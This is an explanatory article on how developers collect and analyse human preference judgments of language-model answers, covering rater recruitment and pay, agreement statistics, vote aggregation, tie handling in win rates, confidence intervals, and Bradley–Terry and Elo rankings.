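Crowd workers can tell when an answer refuses a request, goes off topic or is hard to read. They are easy to recruit in large numbers, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites earlier work in which non-experts' combined judgments were as good as experts' on several language tasks. But combining votes does not remove a mistake that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts from published studies and agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. That task had written category definitions, so the result doesn't show that models would better predict which answer a user prefers.

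In-house staff have time to learn long guidelines and can ask questions about difficult cases. But they may come to share the company's idea of a good answer, or start to recognise its models. Readers of a report can also easily mistake them for customers. Apple's 2026 announcement describes its raters as in-house graders, but says that "users" preferred the new model in the image comparison.

Domain experts can notice errors that look plausible to laypeople. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers in their own fields. The dietitians judged, for example, which answer was more accurate about allergens and which fitted current nutritional guidelines for a disease. Szymanski and colleagues argued that an ordinary user might miss such inaccuracies,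 but they did not test any lay raters. They also asked the experts which answer an average person would find easier to follow. A dietitian has to guess what someone with less knowledge would understand, so a patient may be the better judge of that.

Users know what they meant by the question, and they can find out later whether the advice worked. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to spot a false one. The traveller in the example might well prefer the friendly explanation and discover the mistake only when nobody turns up at the airport on Saturday. A developer who wants to know whether answers are true should therefore ask experts, even if it asks users about everything else.

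### Training, test items and pay

Before hiring InstructGPT's main raters, Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate requests. They mostly chose people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on flagging and ranking, then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Selecting for agreement makes a panel more consistent, but it can fill the panel with people who share the researchers' tastes. This probably had little effect on the result here, because a separate group of raters who had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT about as often.

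Researchers also hide test items among the real ones to catch raters who are not paying attention. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four examples on which earlier raters had strongly agreed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. Yet workers recruited in the same way missed most of the factual errors in the later experiment. Such items catch raters who don't read the answers. To catch those who read them but don't check the facts, a company has to plant answers with known errors.

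Raters also marked the mismatched answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although neither depends on which prompt an answer belongs to. Apparently a bad overall impression lowered the scores on individual dimensions. If a company's model loses on truthfulness, presentation and instruction following, all three losses may therefore reflect the same complaint.

Careless raters are expensive even when their pay is low, because much of their work may have to be discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people and models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. The students were also more accurate (80.8% versus 68.5%), but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

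Pay affects how long people spend on each pair. The crowd workers who looked for errors in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than 2 minutes and 50 seconds. In that time, they were supposed to read two answers, check each for several kinds of error, and look up any facts on Wikipedia or Google. Someone paid by the pair loses money by checking carefully, which may explain some of the missed errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* aimed to pay $12 an hour and raised the payment if the work took longer than estimated.

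A strict time limit would pressure raters to rush, as payment by the pair does. It is better to limit the number of items each rater judges, since tired raters skim. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave each crowd worker only 20 texts for this reason, while each rater in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* had 450 pairs to judge.

To interpret a result, readers need to know who the raters were and what they were told to look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to disclose graders' qualifications, number, recruitment, training and instructions, and how well the graders agreed. In its 2026 announcement, Apple names several grading dimensions and says its graders work in-house, but it does not give their number, training or full instructions.

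### Raters who use chatbots

A rater can now paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, along with a convincing reason. The company then pays for a human verdict but gets one from a language model, possibly one related to the model it is testing. If enough raters do this, human raters and LLM judges will seem to agree more than they do, and studies comparing the two will be unreliable.

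Some projects openly let raters use chatbots. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained models to predict human preferences, could use search engines and leading chatbots under strict guidelines. For questions with objective answers, language models checked the pairs in advance, though raters generally still read the answers themselves. Such checks are a sensible way to catch wrong sums or dates, and they could have helped the crowd workers who overlooked false statements. There is much less reason to let a chatbot decide which answer is more pleasant or useful, because the company hired people to make that judgment. A company can allow AI for checking facts, forbid it for choosing the winner, and record when raters use it.

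### Fixed guidelines and users' own criteria

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which users give models their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards rather than set guidelines. Of the 51 people surveyed, mostly with technical backgrounds, 82% had done this. The criteria respondents selected most often were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and how well the answer fitted their way of working (41%). Standard guidelines cover correctness and clarity, but hired raters have no way of knowing how a particular user works.

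Itzhak and colleagues then tested how much personal criteria matter. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a set of priorities. LLM judges compared answers to 100 programming problems from each user's point of view. If only one program worked, it won. Otherwise, the judges chose according to the user's priorities. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. The answers were the same for both users, so the reversal came entirely from the criteria. When the researchers rewrote the problems to suit each user, GPT-5.1 won 94% of comparisons for the beginner and 82% for the advanced developer.

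The size of these effects is uncertain, because the users were invented and the LLM judges may have exaggerated what a beginner wants. Six graduate students agreed with those judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but Itzhak and colleagues had picked shorter comparisons on which at least two of the LLM judges agreed. Agreement was lower on the few rewritten problems the students judged, and the researchers consider that result inconclusive.

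Fixed guidelines are still useful because they let a company compare this month's result with last month's, and they can give weight to errors that users would overlook. Fixed rules make sense for truthfulness and harm, which should not be judged by a user's taste. For qualities such as length and amount of explanation, a company can ask raters to judge on behalf of a particular kind of user and report each group separately. Averaging the beginner's 9% and the developer's 88% would suggest that the two models were about equally good, which was not true for either kind of user.

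## Why do raters disagree, and how many are needed?

When two raters choose different answers, one of them may have been careless, they may have read the prompt differently, or they may like different things. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of carelessness and helps measure differences in taste, but it doesn't remove those differences. A developer therefore has to know how much raters disagree, and why, to decide how many to hire.

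### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. But two people who never read the answers would still agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own totals for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

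Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers from a new model and an old one, without a tie option:

| | Rater 2 prefers new | Rater 2 prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers new | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Rater 1 prefers old | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 88 of 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 88%. Each prefers the new model in 92% of pairs. If they chose independently at that rate, they would both pick the new model in 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of pairs and both pick the old one in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%, so chance agreement is 85.28%. Kappa is therefore only (0.8800 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.18. If the raters had instead agreed on the new model 44 times and on the old one 44 times, and split the other 12 pairs evenly, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76.

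The low figure matters if the developer wants to find the prompts on which the new model does worse, because at least one rater preferred the old model on 14 pairs, but both preferred it on only two of them. It matters much less if the developer only wants to know which model is better, because both raters gave the new one a win rate of 92%.

Chance-corrected agreement is undefined when all raters give every item the same label, because the formula then divides zero by zero. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people and a language model checked an interviewing agent's conversations for antisocial or impolite responses and found none. Raw agreement was 100%, but the corrected measure could not be calculated.

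Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to panels of three or more raters. For each item, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. With three raters, that share is 1 if all agree, one-third if only two agree, and 0 if all differ. The formula uses the average of these shares in place of raw agreement and calculates chance agreement from the whole panel's mix of verdicts.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

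alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), alpha also works when some ratings are missing, and it can account for how far apart ratings are on the scale. For example, "A is better" and "tie" can count as a smaller disagreement than "A is better" and "B is better". Weighted Cohen's kappa also accounts for this distance when there are two raters.

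### How much do raters agree in practice?

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a language model to talk to people with dementia, using a simulated patient. Six caregivers and four experts in the field compared its responses with those of other models. Three raters judged each of 400 pairs, choosing one response or a tie. Their agreement was 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.59 by alpha, which treated a tie as halfway between the two responses.

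Raters agreed much more when the new model was compared with a weaker opponent. Kappa was 0.78 against the small, untrained model it was built on, but 0.43 against GPT-5.4. Raters' comments on the close comparisons showed that some gave more weight to natural conversation, and others to calming the patient and moving towards the care task. A company can therefore report high agreement by testing its model against a weak opponent, even if its raters are no better.

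Agreement is often lower for general chat. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed two large collections of human judgments on answers to prompts that came mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.27. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately, and the preferences implied by their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.39.

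By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.89 for its 40,476 comparisons. Such figures are comparable only if researchers treat disagreements the same way before calculating agreement. For instance, the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

Researchers also label these numbers inconsistently. Song and colleagues call their alpha of 0.59 "moderate". *SocialPersona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, calls anything below 0.67 "tentative". On 30 responses, its three raters reached 0.79 for fluency and 0.71 for concreteness, but only 0.65 for coverage, which requires more judgment.

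### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

Low agreement does not prove that raters were careless. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Among raters who passed both attention checks, pairs agreed only 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in pairs where some raters preferred one answer and some the other, excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples and often assigned more than one cause to a pair, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

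| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
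| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Raters sometimes have to guess what a user wanted, which the user could have clarified in a sentence. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is wrong. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a type of database. One model described itself as a robust server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

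Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table is good evidence that preferences matter, but it can't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness. The "errors" category refers to faults in the answers, which raters may have missed or weighed differently. If a rater clicked at random, nothing in the answers would reveal it, and the researchers could still have attributed the disagreement to a difference in length. They also found the causes hard to classify, with a kappa of just under 0.6 when three of them labelled the same pairs independently.

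*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic differences between people. A developer can separate the two by showing raters some pairs they have already judged. Suppose raters repeat their own verdicts 80% of the time, but two raters agree only 65% of the time. Random variation affects both figures, so the 15-point gap suggests lasting differences in taste or in how people read the task. Waiting before repeating a pair makes raters less likely to remember their first verdict. Even then, they are unlikely to repeat every verdict, as the users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices.

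To find out whether raters disagree because the prompt is ambiguous or because their tastes differ, the developer can add the missing detail to the prompt and see whether agreement rises. If it does, clarifying prompts is a better use of effort than adding raters.

### What majority voting can and cannot fix

Majority voting gives each pair the verdict that most raters chose. Suppose one answer is better, and three raters each independently recognise it 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, because any of the three can be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five raters and 92.2% with eleven.

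The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose 20% of pairs contain a confident falsehood that fools everyone, and raters are right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 76.6% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise this above 80%. The crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* overlooked most of the errors in authoritative answers, so they probably shared mistakes in this way.

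When a pair has no right answer, a larger panel is more likely to pick the more popular answer. If 60% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces, a panel of 101 will almost certainly choose it, even though the other 40% would still prefer the long one.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Majority voting also gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and each rater's errors together. For pairs without a tie option, it works as follows:

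1. Give each pair a provisional label from its votes. If two of three raters chose A, start with a two-thirds probability that A is better.
2. Using these labels, estimate how often each rater says "A" when A is better, and how often when B is better. Also estimate how often A is better overall.
3. Recalculate each pair's label. For each possible answer, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that every rater would have voted as they did if it were correct. Then scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
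4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each right 60% of the time, Chloe is right 90% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better. On one pair, Ana and Ben vote for A and Chloe votes for B. The probability that A is better and the three vote this way is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018. For B, it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072. Given these votes, the probability that B is better is 0.072 / (0.018 + 0.072), or 80%, so Chloe's vote outweighs the other two.

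The method also accounts for rater habits that simple accuracy scores don't show. If a rater always clicks on A, that vote is equally likely whichever answer is better, so it doesn't affect the label. A rater who misreads the scale and reverses every verdict still provides useful information, as long as most of the others are right.

But the method doesn't check ratings against known correct answers. If Ana and Ben both trust confident answers and Chloe checks the facts, Ana and Ben will often agree, and the calculation may score Chloe as unreliable. It also counts a minority taste as an error. It is therefore best suited to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a program works, and the developer should include some items that experts have already answered.

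It also needs plenty of votes from each rater, because a five-option scale means estimating 20 separate probabilities per person. MultiPref's raters judged about 225 examples each, while HelpSteer2's judged only about 75, which is few for that many probabilities. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) similarly found that spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges could make a model ranking worse, though extra judges improved the ranking when there were many comparisons.

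### More prompts or more raters?

A company with money for 900 verdicts could ask one rater about each of 900 prompts, or three raters about each of 300. The uncertainty in the win rate has two main parts:

variance of win rate = (variance between prompts) / N + (variance between votes on the same prompt) / (N × K)

N is the number of prompts and K is the number of raters per prompt. Extra raters reduce only the second part, while extra prompts reduce both. If every verdict costs the same and prompts are free, one rater per prompt therefore gives the most precise estimate.

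Suppose 60% of people prefer the new model on average, but the share for a single prompt typically differs from that average by 30 percentage points. Without ties, the two variances are then 0.09 and 0.15. The table shows the standard error, roughly how far the measured win rate typically is from the true one. It also shows a second budget of $4,800, where preparing a prompt and its answers costs $10 and each verdict costs $2.

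| Raters per prompt | Prompts with 900 verdicts | Standard error (points) | Prompts with $4,800 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1.6 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.16 | 300 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 180 | 2.6 | 240 | 2.24 |

If prompts are free, one rater per prompt is more efficient, because 514 prompts rated once give about the same precision as 300 prompts rated three times, which takes 900 ratings. Three raters per prompt is the best choice when prompts are expensive, though five is nearly as good.

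The formula leaves out differences between raters that persist across prompts. If some people favour the new model's style, their votes on hundreds of prompts will lean the same way. Suppose raters' personal win rates typically differ from the average by 5 points. With only three raters, this adds an error of about 5 / √3 = 2.9 points, which is more than any figure in the table, and extra prompts cannot reduce it. With 30 raters, the error falls to 0.9 points. A company can use 30 raters and still collect only one verdict per prompt by giving each person different prompts.

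In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring such differences by simulating comparisons between models with real ratings of online comments and chatbot conversations. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored these batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but when it kept them together, it took 2,500.

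Evidence from translation supports using many items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated small studies by repeatedly sampling from a large set of professional ratings, then checked whether these studies ranked the systems the same way. For a fixed budget, they recommend collecting one rating per item, having the same person rate every system's version of a text, and dividing the work equally among raters.

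Their data also show how raters who disagree about individual items can still rank systems similarly overall. They compared two raters' rankings of the systems, on a measure where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. For English–Chinese, the average was 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 when they combined all the documents both raters had rated.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that evaluations often need more than ten raters per item. They are summarising *Forest vs Tree*, in which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated models that predict human labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. One or a few raters per item usually worked best for matching the majority label, but the best number was often in the dozens or hundreds when the goal was to match the full range of opinion.

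Neither goal is the same as estimating a win rate. In the simulation, the worse model had random noise added on every item, but with real chatbots, which one is better often changes from prompt to prompt, so a variety of prompts is more valuable. On the toxic comments, the design that matched the range of opinion with the fewest ratings used 1,000 in total and 120 per item. That covers only about eight comments, and eight prompts are too few to judge a chatbot. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) includes a measure closer to a win rate, which counts the items on which one model matches people better than the other. In its simulated data, more items with fewer ratings each worked best for that measure.

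Several raters per prompt are necessary if the developer needs a dependable verdict on each individual prompt, for example to study failures or test an LLM judge. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over K raters:

reliability of average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. Müller and colleagues found an r of 0.30 for satisfaction with film conversations, so it would take ten raters to reach a combined reliability of 0.8 and 21 to reach 0.9. A developer should calculate r separately for each kind of task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six tests. The panel's combined reliability was nearly perfect, but the researchers warn that such a figure can hide large differences between tests.

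### Keeping the spread of votes

Reducing each prompt to a majority label can greatly exaggerate a win. Suppose five raters compare each of two new models with the current one on 100 prompts:

| | Votes for and against the new model | Share of votes won | Share of majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5–0 on 60 prompts, 0–5 on 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Model Y | 3–2 on all 100 prompts | 60% | 100% |

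Both models won 300 of 500 votes. Model X is clearly better at some requests and clearly worse at others, so the developer should find out which ones. Model Y splits raters on every prompt, perhaps because it writes longer answers, and a length setting may help more than another round of training. Majority labels make Y appear to win every prompt, while the 60% share of votes hides the difference between X and Y. Reporting how many prompts ended 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 takes one extra line and shows both patterns.

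Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that scores answers can learn to predict where people will disagree. On MultiPref, a standard model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 at telling pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Training the same kind of model on every individual vote did not help. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did modestly better, reaching 0.62, and was just as good at predicting which answer raters preferred.

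An LLM judge's verdicts also barely reflected disagreement among human raters. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the divisive pairs and 73.1% of the pairs with a clear human preference. The researchers then used a model trained to predict the spread of ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an LLM judge. On 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused. The judge preferred the answers that complied in all 21 cases, so a company with a cautious policy would lose points on questions that divide people.

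Developers should therefore store every vote with an anonymous code for the rater. The code lets them estimate individual error rates, check whether a few people account for the result, and look for groups of raters who consistently want different things.

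## How are individual votes turned into win rates and rankings?

Developers usually summarize votes between two language models as a win rate, which depends heavily on how they handle ties. To compare many language models, they use a statistical model to turn the votes into a score for each one. Both win rates and scores need a measure of uncertainty, since a different sample of prompts and raters would have given different numbers.

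### What counts as a win?

In June 2026, Apple announced that raters preferred its new on-device model on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. It did not describe the other 31.1%, which were presumably ties. The same votes give three different win rates:

- If ties count as losses, the new model won 45.6%.
- If ties count as half a win for each model, it won 45.6 + 31.1 / 2, or about 61%.
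- If ties don't count at all, it won 45.6 / (45.6 + 23.3), or about 66%.

Apple used two of these rules in one announcement. For prompts with images, it reported that the new on-device model won "more than 61 percent of the time" when raters had a preference. Under the same rule, the text result is 66%, not 45.6%, so the improvement looks smaller for images than for text. The table applies all three rules to Apple's other results, again assuming that the missing votes were ties.

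| Comparison with previous system | New preferred | Old preferred | Ties as losses | Ties as halves | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device model, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 46% | 61% | 66% |
| Server model, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 65% | 78% | 88% |
| Server model, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 38% | 64% | 80% |
| Dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 45% | 64% | 72% |

The server model's image result is the worst of the four if ties count as losses and the second best if ties are dropped. More than half of its image comparisons were ties, so raters often saw no improvement, but they rarely preferred the old model.

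Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Rating systems that ignored ties predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, even though those votes included ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but barely more likely between models with similar ratings. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, the tie is weak evidence about which one is better at harder tasks.

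Dropping ties is therefore reasonable when the aim is to find the better model. A company deciding whether an upgrade is worth its cost should keep them, because they show how often people wouldn't notice a difference.

Many sites also let voters say that both answers are bad, but sites and analysts treat these votes differently. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written browser games, counts them as half a win for each side, while some analysts of Arena's data leave them out. The choice matters more over time because these votes have become more common on Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed and found that, for the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose when the same voter judged the same pair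 again, so new voters were not the only cause. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes for one model or the other, the stronger model's share did not change during 2024.

Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of decisive votes and ordinary ties stay at 15% of all votes. That rise in "both are bad" votes would lower its wins from 41.7% to 37.0% of all votes, even though neither model had changed. Its win rate would fall from about 57% to 56% if ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes each counted as half a win, and would stay at 60% if both were excluded.

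The question raters are asked also affects how often they choose a tie. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two models at once and compare them. Only 10% of the votes on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. A model that won 70% of the decisive votes on both questions would score 68% overall but 57% on trust if each tie counted as half a win. Publishing the number of wins, losses, ties and "both bad" votes is the simplest protection against all these problems, because it lets readers apply their own rule.

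### How certain is a win rate?

Apple gave no sample size or margin of error. Suppose its text result came from 1,000 prompts with one vote each, and score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The standard error of the average is

standard error = √(variance of the scores / number of votes) = √(0.160 / 1,000) = 1.26 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from 58.7% to 63.6%. If Apple repeated the test many times with new prompts, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true win rate. With ties dropped, only 689 votes remain, and the interval is 66.2% plus or minus 3.5 points.

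*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula and warns against using the shortcut for plain wins and losses, √(p(1 − p) / n), on scores that include halves. Here, the shortcut would give a margin of 3.0 points instead of 2.5. Neither formula works well for small samples. If a model won all ten of its comparisons, both would give zero uncertainty for its 100% win rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on these formulas when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

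The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. Three raters who judge the same prompt see the same two answers, so if one prefers the new model, the others probably will too. Miller's correction groups the votes into clusters, one for each prompt:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum over all pairs of votes in the same cluster of the product of their deviations from the average) / n²

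The sum counts each pair of votes in both orders. If two votes on a prompt are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and increases the variance. If the votes on a prompt are unrelated, these products tend to cancel out. When every prompt has K votes with a correlation of r between them, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1 + (K − 1) × r.

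In the earlier example of three raters judging 300 prompts, two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.375. Treating all 900 votes as independent would give a standard error of 1.63 points instead of 2.16. Ignoring correlation can understate the standard error by much more. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points calculated by treating the questions as independent.

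A rater's votes on different prompts are also correlated, because the rater's tastes persist across prompts. A developer can treat each rater's votes as a cluster, but three raters make only three clusters, too few to show how much raters differ. On public sites, the problem is that the same people vote repeatedly. Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Its operators can group votes by user, but outsiders may not be able to. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent release of Arena votes that did not identify voters, so it treated every vote as coming from a different user.

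### How many votes are enough?

Suppose a new model would win 55% of decisive votes in the long run. A company wants an 80% chance of detecting that it is better than the old one, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two are equal. It needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)²

or roughly 780 independent decisive votes. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If 31.1% of comparisons are ties, as in Apple's text result, the company needs about 1,130 comparisons. If it also has three raters judge each prompt, with the correlation above, it needs nearly 2,000 verdicts.

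The number of votes needed to tell two models apart rises quickly as the models get closer. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 190 independent decisive votes, while distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 4,900. A company that tests only 100 prompts will usually miss a modest improvement, so a "not significant" result is weak evidence that the models are equal.

Comparing many models raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, corrects for this by testing every pair and requiring stronger evidence for each one.

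### From pairs to a ranking

A site with 50 models has 1,225 possible pairs, and some of them will have few votes or none. Raw win rates are also unfair, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. The Bradley–Terry model deals with both problems by giving each system a strength, π, and assuming that the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their strengths. If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two votes for every one that B wins. In general,

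P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

Writing s for the natural logarithm of π, this becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, as in Thurstone's method, but follows a logistic curve instead of the bell curve. The odds also multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

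To estimate the strengths, a computer looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable. That probability, the likelihood, is the product of the model's probabilities for every vote. Suppose there are three models and 100 decisive votes on each pair. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and A beats C 75–25. The logarithm of the likelihood is

60 ln P(A beats B) + 40 ln P(B beats A) + 60 ln P(B beats C) + 40 ln P(C beats B) + 75 ln P(A beats C) + 25 ln P(C beats A)

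The likelihood of the observed votes is highest when every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If the three models were equally strong, each would be expected to win 100 of its 200 votes, but A won 135, B won 100 and C won 65. The computer therefore raises A's strength, lowers C's, and repeats the adjustment until the expected and actual wins match. With B's strength set to 1, A's strength is 1.64 and C's is 0.61.

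| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 62.1% |
| B against C | 60% | 62.1% |
| A against C | 75% | 72.9% |

The fitted rates for A add up to its actual total of 135 wins, but no single pair matches exactly because two strength ratios have to account for three win rates. If the site had collected ten times as many votes on A against C, the fitted rate for that pair would have been closer to 75%. Chiang and colleagues keep frequently shown pairs from dominating the fit by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show that pair. They also use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the logistic curve is only approximately right, but don't by themselves account for repeated votes by the same person.

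*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one large set of Arena votes, the variance of results around the fitted win rates was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. Confidence intervals that assume independence would need to be about 31% wider to account for this. Repeat voters, changes in the prompts and flaws in the statistical model may all contribute to the extra variance.

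### Elo points and expected wins

Public rankings usually show scores in the 1,000s, on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R(i) − R(j)) / 400))

One unit of s is about 174 Elo points. If B is rated 1000 in the three-model example, A is rated 1086 and C is rated 914.

In chess, the rating changes after every game:

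new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Under Elo with K set at 10, a player rated 100 points above an opponent gains 3.6 points for winning and loses 6.4 for losing. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits a person whose play improves. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve, so it is better to use all the votes at once. Chatbot Arena started with Elo updates and later switched to Bradley–Terry, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. The current software from LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, also uses Bradley–Terry, with an optional adjustment for style.

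| Elo gap | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

It is easy to make mistakes when converting a rating gap into a win rate. Moondra and colleagues say that a 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models gives the higher-ranked model a 53% chance of winning, which is the formula's result with base e instead of base 10. The correct figure is 57%, which is still a small advantage for a gap of 49 places.

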